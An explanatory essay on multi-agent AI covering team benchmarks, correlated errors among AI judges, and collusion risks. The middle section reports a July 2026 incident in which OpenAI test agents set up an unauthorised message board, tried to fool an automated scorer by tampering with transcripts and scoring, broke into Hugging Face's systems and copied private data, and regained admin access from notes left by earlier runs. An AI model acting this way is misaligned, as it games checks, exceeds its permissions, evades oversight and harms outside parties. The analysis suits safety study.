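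Most of these teams consisted of copies of a single model, so they provide little evidence about agents with different strengths. Kim and colleagues first tried to test this with 13 mixed teams on the web-search tasks. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger member. These results don't support the idea that mixing models is valuable in itself. However, the mixed models differed mainly in general ability, while the hypothesis concerns agents that are each best at something.

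The mixed teams give some evidence against expecting sudden gains from a cleverer orchestrator, at least on web search. In all three companies' model families, a centralised team did better with strong assistants and a weak orchestrator than with weak assistants and a strong orchestrator. But Tomašev and colleagues are thinking of a better method for matching tasks to agents in a large network. The orchestrator may matter more when choosing among thousands of unfamiliar agents than when directing a few copies of a known model.

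### What a message leaves out

There is a mathematical reason to expect one agent to do at least as well as a team under certain conditions. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, base it on a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent can see, and M the messages that a team produces from C. The inequality states that

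I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Summarising a document cannot add information about the answer that the document did not contain. An agent that has C could write the messages M itself and then do whatever the team does with them, so its lowest achievable rate of error cannot be higher than the team's.

The argument assumes that one agent can see everything the team sees and use it perfectly. Tran and Kiela tested how far the conclusion holds in practice. They used questions that require finding several facts in sequence, such as a book's author, then the author's birthplace, then the river that runs through it. They compared one agent with five kinds of team, using four models and capping the total tokens each arrangement could use for reasoning. The table gives the average accuracy for one agent and three of the team designs.

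| Cap on reasoning tokens | One agent | Agents working in sequence | Debate | Several attempts and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

With a cap of 100 tokens, the models produced no useful reasoning in either arrangement, so Tran and Kiela put little weight on those results. At every higher cap, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best, and it generally used fewer tokens than the teams. Debate was the team method that came closest to beating the single agent. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it often scored highest on the harder questions, though the differences were within the margin of error.

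The single agent gained almost nothing from extra tokens after the first thousand, while the design with several attempts and a judge improved from 33.3 to 42.0 per cent. A theoretical paper, *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), treats this as a choice between "scaling up", which gives the whole budget to one agent, and "scaling out", which shares it among many. It models how quickly a single agent improves with more computing on a given task. If further thinking helps one agent very little, several agents can more easily outperform it. In these experiments, though, scaling out only caught up with the single agent.

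A single agent and a team could still have done better together than either did alone. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 389 of 1,175 hard questions correctly as a single agent and 337 as a sequential team. The team was right on 72 questions that the single agent got wrong. Always choosing the correct answer when either had one would therefore have raised the total to 461, or 39 per cent instead of 33, but would have required running both. The single agent sometimes erred by exploring too few possibilities, while the team explored more but was more likely to drift away from the question.

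Tran and Kiela also made the text harder for the agents to use. When they replaced 30 per cent of it with random words, the single agent kept its lead. At 70 per cent, the sequential team was clearly better, perhaps because dividing the work into steps helped it filter out the random words. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, the single agent stayed ahead. They ran this part with only one model, and few real documents are 70 per cent random, so the result shows that a team can do better when information is badly corrupted, but not that this happens often.

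The assumption that one agent can see everything matters more for patchwork AGI. Suppose a bank's agent can read a customer's balance and a hospital's agent can read the same customer's bill. Neither alone can work out whether the customer can pay. If one sends the other what it knows, the receiving agent gains new information, and the inequality does not imply that this exchange makes anything worse. The inequality applies when a developer divides up a task that one agent could do, but not when the information or permissions were divided to begin with.

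A developer who has the choice may be able to use a single agent in place of a team. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) replaces each team member with a skill that one agent can load when needed. The single agent performed almost as well as the teams, with far fewer tokens and less delay. Once the library of skills grew past a certain size, the agent became worse at choosing the right one, mainly because too many skills resembled each other. Arranging the skills in a hierarchy helped.

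### Teams that ignore their experts

The agents in the worked example let the best member do each part, but real agents often do not. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) studied teams without an orchestrator or assigned roles. Four models gave their opinions, discussed the problem for four rounds and took a majority vote.

The paper's standard is "strong synergy", a term from research on human teams for a team that does at least as well as its best member. A composite capability requires slightly more, because the group has to reach a level that its best member does not. To compare different tests, the paper expresses the team's shortfall as a percentage of the best member's score. If the best member scored 80 and the team 60, the shortfall would be 25 per cent.

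In one exercise borrowed from psychology, a team of AI models ranks 15 items by how much they would help astronauts survive after a crash on the Moon. The researchers could give one model the reasoning behind NASA's ranking and leave the others to guess. On exercises of this kind, the teams did worse than their expert, even when the researchers told every member who the expert was. On five academic tests, with teams drawn from models that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the shortfall ranged from 6.3 to 41.1 per cent.

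In the transcripts, the members looked for a compromise between the expert's view and everybody else's, much like the agents that averaged their abilities. Teams that compromised more did worse, and so did larger teams. Earlier research found that human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is, but Pappu and colleagues did not test people.

These results are evidence against a patchwork that organises itself through conversation among equals. They are weaker evidence against one in which an orchestrator sends each part of a task to one agent and uses the answer, because no agent then has to persuade the others. Compromise also protected the team when the researchers told one member to sabotage it. Performance barely fell, because the other members diluted bad advice just as they diluted good advice.

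### If single models become broadly capable

One premise of the patchwork hypothesis is already out of date. Tomašev and colleagues argued that individual agents still had large gaps, noting that most models had time horizons below 3 hours on software tasks. By May 2026, the best models had horizons too long for METR to measure reliably. This weakens the case that general ability will have to come from many limited agents, though a model with a long horizon on software may still have gaps elsewhere.

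Suppose that A, B and C in the worked example all switch to a new model that scores 9 on planning and knowledge. Their access stays at 2, 3 and 9, because a better model doesn't automatically bring new accounts or permissions. Agent C now passes every requirement alone, so the capability that used to require the group belongs to whichever agent has the access. Testing agents one at a time would now reveal this capability, provided the testers gave C the permissions it has in use.

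A group can still do what no member can do alone if access is divided among its members. If one of a company's agents can register new suppliers and another can approve payments to them, neither can complete a purchase from a new supplier without the other's help or a way around the restriction. The same applies when each agent has private information that the others need. Teams can also save time, however capable their members are. Anthropic reports that running agents and searches in parallel cut the time for complex research by up to 90 per cent.

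Groups could also matter at a higher level of ability. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) assume that somebody has built human-level AI and ask how it might develop into artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they describe as a system more capable than large organisations of people. They discuss four routes: larger versions of existing systems, new kinds of AI, AI that improves AI, and large collectives of agents. On this view, a patchwork could begin with members that are already general, which makes it closer to Ngo's collective than to a network of limited specialists.

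The number of available agents could grow quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms together increase effective computing power about tenfold each year. If that continued for a decade, the world could run more than eight billion copies of an agent for each one it can run today. They stress that the estimate is uncertain and that growth may slow much sooner.

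More copies would not produce a proportionate gain if they had to keep each other informed. In tests by Kim and colleagues, the number of turns a team needed grew faster than its size. One agent took about 7 turns, and their fitted curve predicts about 157 for a team of ten. They tested teams of up to nine agents, and they leave open whether much larger groups would develop useful specialisation on their own or spend most of their effort on messages.

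## What happened when hundreds of AI agents pooled their work in July 2026?

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents formed a group inside OpenAI's own tests, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. The group was far larger than any team in Kim and colleagues' experiments. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

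Two accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concentrates on how the agents reasoned and worked together. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave its own explanation in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which it published alongside a longer technical report.

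The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each task is to retrieve a hidden string of characters by using one specified flaw in a program. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for many days. It switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

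On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task noticed that other agents were using the same internal service, and it left a request for help there. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the service as a message board. By the end of 13 July, they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden string for any task without using the flaw, and could have submitted it for full marks. But some of them had read the ExploitGym paper, and they concluded that an automated scorer would also read each agent's transcript, the record of its actions, and fail any agent that had cheated. The group spent the following days trying to deceive this scorer, which the paper describes but OpenAI's version of the test did not use.

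The agents attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked. The attack grew quickly on 11 July, and by early the next morning the agents had reached many of the company's internal systems and copied private data. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect its tests with the break-in until 20 July.

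### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI chose the period they would investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI requested. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed some details of how it had trained the main model. The investigators could not run that model because OpenAI had closed off access to it. They state that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

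The investigators first worked from roughly 285 transcripts selected by OpenAI, which turned out to contain only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 more, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and could trace 93 of them to the exact action that sent them.

Nobody could read that much text in six days, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues found that it made errors, some of which they missed for a while, and that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Sol had also taken part in the incident, and they could not rule out that its reports were misleading. They warn that Sol may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. The figure of 700 attackers and most of the descriptions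 of teamwork depend on Sol's reading, so they deserve less trust than the message count, which comes from searches of the board itself.

### A coordinator, its delegates and its volunteers

About ten hours after the board opened, a new agent announced that it had the same impossible task as the agent that had started the board, but a much larger remaining budget, and asked for notes. The older agent sent it a file of findings and handed over the research. The new agent became the group's most active coordinator in the days before the attack.

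The coordinator pursued three ways of fooling the scorer: substituting an easier program for the one in the task, tampering with transcripts, and tampering with the scoring itself. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that these made up about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while the coordinator was active, with the share falling from about 20 per cent on 9 July to about 5 per cent by 11 July. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the coordinator.

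This arrangement was looser than the orchestrated teams in the experiments. Other agents, not the coordinator, led the attack on Hugging Face and sorted newcomers into what they called "lanes". The coordinator sent a few requests, found nothing relevant to its own plan and apparently stopped pursuing the attack.

The agents also developed rules for sharing work. An agent could "own" a file or project, and could post HOLD to make others wait or VETO to stop a proposal. In one team, a file disappeared while its owner, the only agent supposed to replace it, was silent. A second agent with a spare copy looked up what the team had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. On another occasion, an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea after a second agent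 vetoed it as social engineering.

But the rules often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, then went ahead. Another complained that a fellow agent's programs were blocking its work and that requests to pause had gone unanswered. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began publishing cryptographic keys so that others could check who had written a message. Even so, one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

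Some of the research required agents to risk their own tasks. The coordinator had long-running agents recruit others whose budgets were nearly exhausted. One recruiter pressed a reluctant volunteer, arguing that its score was already lost because it had seen the hidden string, while the experiment's result would save hundreds. An early volunteer tried to force its computing environment to restart and never reported back. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

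Wijk and colleagues call some of the reasoning altruistic, and several agents did write that an experiment would help their peers and not themselves. But many volunteers expected to fail the scoring whatever they did, so they had little to lose. The agent that had proposed one kind of risky experiment removed its own version minutes before submitting its answer, because it judged that the risk to its score outweighed what the others would learn.

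### Where the parts of the bundle were

Each agent had the hacking skill and could plan for itself. The coordinators added plans that covered many agents, and the agents shared those plans through the board. The agents drew their knowledge from the models' training, the ExploitGym paper and whatever any agent had found and posted. For example, the working credentials for Hugging Face reached the whole group as soon as one agent discovered them.

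The agents also showed some of what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. OpenAI reports that some of them stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials because these might help the group. Few had a clear account of how the attack would help. The agent that led much of it reasoned that other agents' logs might contain something new, that it had a large budget, and that it could help the others.

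Sol classified the reasons why 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. The investigators did not have time to check the results in detail.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or reach it | 97 |
| To find solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| To gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
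| Another agent's assignment, or a division of labour | 25 |
| To reset the program in the task | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think learning about the scorer mattered more. On either reading, most agents joined to help with their own tasks, and only a quarter of the sample joined even partly because of an assignment or a division of labour. OpenAI had also given them all the same kind of instruction, so almost every member had the objective from the start.

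Posts on the board could still change what an agent did. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it. Another agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. A few agents read the board and refused to take part. Searches of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, and none that tried.

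Shared records, such as the successor's file of notes, kept the work going after single runs ended. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 19 July agents running on a different model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to an internal service. The later agents had their own reasons to want access and needed only the tools, so this can happen even if no goal or plan survives from the earlier runs.

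Such records are easy to delete, but deleting them may not help for long. Agents had built an earlier message board in May, during training, and OpenAI erased it on 6 July as a side effect of rebuilding the service that held it. Agents in the new tests had another one running within two days. OpenAI had trained the main model while the first board existed, so the model itself may have learned to look for one. The simultaneous stop on 12 July was more effective, ending the runs of all eleven agents that Sol had ranked as the attack's main coordinators. Activity on the board fell sharply, although some remaining agents went back to working on OpenAI's own systems.

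### Whether one agent could have done it

OpenAI claims that pooling work and computing power let the agents do far more than any one of them might have achieved alone. Wijk and colleagues, more cautiously, think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The agents built easier versions of many of the programs in the test, developed tools for disguising some of their recorded actions, and learned the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

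The strongest example of pooled work is the agents' effort to learn about the scorer. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, before scoring began, so no agent could observe its own scoring. Some agents therefore left behind a small program that would send a report to the board during scoring. An agent that did this gained nothing and might fail its task if the program malfunctioned, but the rest of the group could read the report. At least a dozen agents offered help with the attempt that finally revealed part of the scoring command.

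An agent working alone could not have learned this and then used it. But the experiment needed only a series of runs and a record that outlasted them, so agents working one after another, each leaving notes for the next, might have managed it too.

There is less evidence about the other milestones. Wijk and colleagues say they would need further experiments to know how hard these were. Nobody tested a single agent with the group's combined budget. In the experiments with equal budgets, that comparison made many teams look unimpressive.

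The group also never achieved its main aim, a general way to fool the scorer, during the period the investigators studied. The investigators find it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. For instance, agents noticed that their computing environments sometimes reset, and one of them predicted when the next wave of resets would come and persuaded others to hurry their experiments, but no wave came at that time. The mistaken belief about the scorer spread in the same way and did far more harm, since any agent that had ignored the board's warnings and submitted the string would have passed.

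### Similar agents, trained to work together

About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a single research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models were good at hacking. One agent found the Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and, early the next day, the first way to get private files out of the company's servers. The agents differed in their tasks, their remaining budgets and what they happened to have discovered. This makes the group much closer to Ngo's collective of similar, generally able members than to a group of different specialists.

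The agents' similarity may have made cooperation easier. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too terse to make sense alone. They suggest this was because the readers were copies of the same model, or similar models, working on similar tasks. Agents from different developers would not have that advantage. Many of the 1,200 agents also faced the same obstacle, so a single trick would have helped all of those agents. The incident therefore provides little evidence about what happens when someone connects weak components, or components with different skills and jobs.

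The cooperation was partly the result of training. OpenAI says it trained the main model to persist and to collaborate with other agents. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, has described this kind of training in interviews, which the newsletter Understanding AI summarised in October 2026. The company places some models in environments with other agents, gives them messaging tools, and encourages them to achieve objectives together. He called this very difficult to train. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. This may partly explain why teams of older models gained so little.

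OpenAI believes the unauthorised boards began when models carried these habits over to tasks they were supposed to do alone. Such communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. The earliest message OpenAI has found dates from 12 May, when an agent missing a file it needed left a note asking whether any other agent had it.

The tests also ran without the software that surrounds OpenAI's products. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI reports that the rate of attacks can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and instructions. If OpenAI's figure holds up, the same model can be much more or less dangerous depending on the system around it, and the July agents show how the model behaved in an unusually permissive system.

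### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents working together had taken a few days to solve a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI had chosen that problem and wanted the agents to cooperate, whereas in July the agents took assignments from one another that competed with the ones OpenAI had given them.

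According to Understanding AI, Brown attributed less than 10 per cent of the mathematical result to the use of many agents, and the rest to the strength of the new model. He had no evidence that the project needed 10,000 agents. A thousand might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not run the comparison because it would have cost too much.

Understanding AI suggests that the agents mainly saved time, and that one copy of the model might have found the answer eventually. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 fit this reading. Results improved most when the number of agents rose from one to ten. Within two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

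Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, has estimated how quickly the returns from adding agents diminish, using a measure economists apply to human teams. N workers speed up a task by a factor of N^λ, where λ is 1 if they never get in each other's way and lower if they do. Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of Sol agents, about the same as for people. On that estimate, 1,000 agents would work 32 to 126 times as fast as one, and 10,000 would work 100 to 631 times as fast. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 agents would multiply the cost by ten and the speed by three to five.

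A formula of this kind assumes that one agent could finish the task given enough time, which may not always be true. Understanding AI also describes a paper that Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, released on 17 September. In it, teams of agents scored higher on some tests than single agents with ample time and resources, and completed one task that the single agent never finished. The paper covers only a few tasks, and the teams' advantage was greatest on long ones where the agents could check their progress.

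## Do separate AI systems need a shared goal to be dangerous together?

Several AI systems can do harm together even if none of them meets the condition in Carlsmith's argument, which is seeking power because of a flawed objective. Sometimes they can do so without sharing a goal.

Suppose an online pharmacy uses one AI system to write prescriptions and another company's system to check them. The two might cooperate against the pharmacy's wishes, with the checker passing unsafe prescriptions because both systems are rewarded for every sale. Or both might have learned the same wrong dose from the same web page, so that one prescribes an overdose and the other approves it, without either aiming to cause one. Or each might do exactly what its owner asks and still contribute to harm. If systems at thousands of pharmacies supply antibiotics whenever the drugs would help a patient even slightly,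 bacteria become resistant sooner and the drugs stop working for everyone.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) gives a wider classification of how groups of AI systems fail. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the paper, defines three failure modes. The table adds an invented example of each.

| Failure mode | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
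| Miscoordination | Systems with the same goal fail to cooperate | Two of a hospital's delivery robots block each other in a corridor |
| Conflict | Systems fail to cooperate because their goals differ | Two hospitals' buying agents outbid each other until neither can afford enough of a scarce drug |
| Collusion | Systems cooperate where they should not, for example in a market | Two pharmacies' pricing agents keep prices high |

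Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures, including selection pressures, network effects and emergent agency, in which a group starts to behave as a single agent. The antibiotic problem can count as conflict, since each system serves a different patient and none holds back for the sake of the rest. The shared overdose fits none of the three modes, because the two systems would have made the same mistake if they had never interacted.

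### Collusion

Drexler's plan for safe AI services relies on some systems to criticise what others propose, which works only if the critics do not side with the proposers. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he restates an argument from his 2019 report that people can prevent critics from doing so. He considers systems that answer questions with superhuman skill and might give deceptive answers if they could get away with it. He argues that how likely these systems are to deceive people together depends on how people arrange them.

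| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| Deception that works even if some systems refuse to join | Deception that fails if one system refuses |
| Similar systems with a common history and similar goals | Systems with different training, opposed goals and different roles |
| Free communication | A few limited channels |
| Repeated decisions that the other systems can see | Single decisions that they mostly cannot see |
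| Systems that all know the situation they are in | Systems that lack this knowledge |

Drexler thinks developers will often choose the arrangements on the right for ordinary reasons. Competing proposals give people a better choice, a critic with a different background finds different faults, and a fixed model that treats each question separately gives more stable results.

Suppose a city asks one system to design a bridge and twenty others to look for faults. The designer hides a flaw, and the deception fails if any critic reports it. If each critic would keep quiet with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that all twenty keep quiet is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. But if the critics are copies that always decide alike, the chance is still 90 per cent. Drexler accepts that copies can support one another's deceptions, and says that for some purposes people have to treat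 any number of copies as a single source of information.

Extra systems also help less when a deception can succeed without all of them. Authoritarian rulers often keep their inner circles small, because in a large circle a plotter may find enough allies for a coup without winning over everyone. The bridge critics are different because one honest critic is enough to expose the plot.

Drexler claims that some arrangements prevent collusion, contrary to the assumption that highly capable systems will always collude. An example of an arrangement that fails therefore does not refute him. The example still matters to anyone deciding which safety methods to develop, because an arrangement that prevents collusion is of little use if developers will not build it. Critics expect most models to be connected to the internet, where they are most profitable and where people will find it hardest to limit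 what the models send each other.

A more basic reply is that systems much cleverer than people would find a way to cooperate if they all gained from it, even if their goals differed. For example, two systems might each want sole control of a company. If people discover this, they will shut both systems down and neither will get anything. If both keep quiet, they can seize the company and toss a coin for it, which gives each an even chance. Each prefers that to nothing, so they have a reason to cooperate even though only one can win.

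People could try to change this calculation by offering an informer something it values more than an even chance. The informer would have to believe that people would keep their promise and stay in charge long enough to do so. Some critics think very capable systems could predict one another well enough to trust each other, while people could not predict them well enough to join in. Others answer that systems with varied goals have no special reason to prefer one another, and that some might side with people. There is no evidence yet about systems that capable. Drexler also rejects a premise of the reply, because he thinks a system can answer questions very well without lasting goals that a conspiracy could serve.

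For existing systems, similarity is the more immediate problem. Developers train general models on much of the same public text, and the cheapest way for a company to get twenty critics is to run one model twenty times. Developers may also train models to cooperate, as OpenAI did with the agents that helped their peers in July 2026. Those similar agents, with their open message board, fit Drexler's list well, but they are evidence against his expectation that developers will usually avoid the arrangements on the left.

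AI systems in a market can cooperate without sharing a goal or even communicating. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* includes a case study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing software. Economists had found that where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose if both used such software but not if only one did. Drivers paid more, although each program worked for its own station's owner. Each program may have learned that a price cut leads the other station to cut its price too. The stations meet several of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion, since there are few of them, they set prices repeatedly, and they display those prices publicly.

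### Shared mistakes

The calculation about the bridge critics works the same way if every critic is honest. Suppose two AI systems check plans for danger and each misses 10 per cent of the dangerous ones. If their misses are independent, both miss the same plan 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of the time. In general, if each misses a share *p* and their misses have a correlation of *r*, the share that both miss is

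*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

The correlation is 0 if the two checkers miss plans independently, and 1 if they always miss the same plans. If each checker misses 10 per cent of plans and the correlation is 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5 per cent. The second checker then catches less than half of the plans the first one misses, instead of the nine-tenths it would catch if the correlation were 0.

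*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models share mistakes on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and size.

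Later studies tested models as judges, the role they would have in checking other systems. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one if their errors had been independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge and about 94 per cent for a simulated panel of equally accurate but independent judges.

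Kohli expresses the loss as a number of independent votes. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they are worth

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent votes. Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are therefore worth about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6.

Kohli's panel included older models such as GPT-4o, but newer models' errors do not seem to be more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, pick the better of two answers. The models were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Among all the leading models in the study, those from different companies shared errors about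 as much as three of Google's Gemini models did. Buying the checker from another supplier may therefore add less protection than it seems to.

The table applies the correlations from these two studies to a pair of checkers that each miss 10 per cent of dangerous plans.

| Pair of checkers | Correlation of errors | Plans that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1.0% |
| A leading commercial model and a small open-weight one | 0.07 | 1.6% |
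| Two small open-weight models | 0.20 | 2.8% |
| Two judges from the panel of nine | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| Two of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 6.0% |

Mixing strong and weak models may raise the low figure in the second row. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the panel went from being worth 1.9 independent votes to 3.8, but the small models were also wrong much more often. On the main test, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, while the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3 per cent by themselves. On a second test, on safety, the mixed panel scored 71.3 per cent and those three scored 68.0. Hossain and colleagues warn that the number of independent votes does not predict how accurate a majority will be.

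A similar problem appears when models answer questions instead of judging answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that when several models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

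Some of these shared answers may have been wrongly counted as errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions on which all 37 of its models were marked wrong, and found models agreeing with one another because the test was flawed. Kohli compared the judges with the majority view of 100 people, and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. The causes of the remaining errors are also uncertain. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models shared errors even with a different kind of AI judge. Its suggested causes include similar training, overly literal reading and a reluctance to give top marks, but its data could not distinguish between them.

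None of these tests measured whether models overlook dangerous plans, so the figures of 5 or 6 per cent are only illustrations. The direction of the effect still matters for Carlsmith's argument, because two honest checkers with the same blind spot can let through a power-seeking system's plans without seeking power themselves or cooperating with that system.

AI systems that make similar judgements can also hurt people when no system is checking another. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated twenty firms that use language models to rank the same job applicants, with each firm interviewing its top quarter. If the firms' preferences were random and independent, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent, of the applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. Part of that overlap is legitimate, since good judges should agree about unsuitable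 applicants. The rest comes from models undervaluing the same people in the same way, although no firm decided to shut them out of the whole market.

### Harm from obedient systems

Systems can also contribute to a bad result when every one of them follows its instructions correctly. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that models which are safe individually can fail as a group. Their paper is conceptual and has no experiments. In one of its examples, a hospital's models might each follow the rules on private data, with one releasing patients' ages and another their postcodes. Someone who combined the two releases could then identify a patient.

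Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, applied this idea to the whole economy in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his main story, companies adopt software that manages their staff, and those that do not adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, too quickly for regulators to follow. They sell people many cheap goods, which makes it hard to show in court that they do harm. By the time people agree that the companies are working against humanity's long-term interests, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can no longer survive.

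Critch then varies who does what. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract more business, so the strict ones relax theirs. Each version ends the same way because competition still rewards whoever produces faster with fewer people. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant, in which different people may lead at different times and anyone who wanders off hurries to catch up. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, explained that it directs attention to roles and market structure rather than to what particular firms do.

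Such a process is predictable and survives the loss or replacement of individual companies, as an agent made of many parts might. Critch nevertheless advises against calling it an agent. Nothing in the process has to understand what power does or plan to gain power. He compares competition to a control loop, which corrects deviations from a course as a thermostat does, and Carlsmith's definition of a planner excludes thermostats.

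Critics of Critch's story have asked why a fully automated company would harm its owners. If its AI systems did what the shareholders wanted, it could trade and produce as efficiently as its rivals and spend the proceeds on whatever the shareholders valued. This objection has some force. The companies' real objectives in the story are opaque and come from training that rewarded productivity, so some of the AI systems seem to be misaligned, and better alignment might prevent the story's ending.

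Separate AI systems could cause harm together even if each is well aligned with its owner. For example, ten people each own an automated factory on the same lake. Dumping waste saves a factory's owner 3 units of money and costs each of the ten owners 1 unit in damage to the lake. An owner whose factory dumps therefore gains 2, whatever the others do, so a system that faithfully maximises its owner's income will dump. If all ten dump, each owner saves 3 but suffers damage of 10, and ends up 7 worse off than if nobody had. The owners could agree to stop, and AI systems might make such an agreement easier to negotiate and monitor. But agreements can break down when somebody profits by staying outside, as Critch's competing countries illustrate.

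Such problems are much older than AI, and people have solved some of them. Critics have therefore asked for a thorough study of one process, with evidence that it exists and an account of how it would lead to catastrophe. Critch's stories show how such a process could work but give no estimate of how likely it is.

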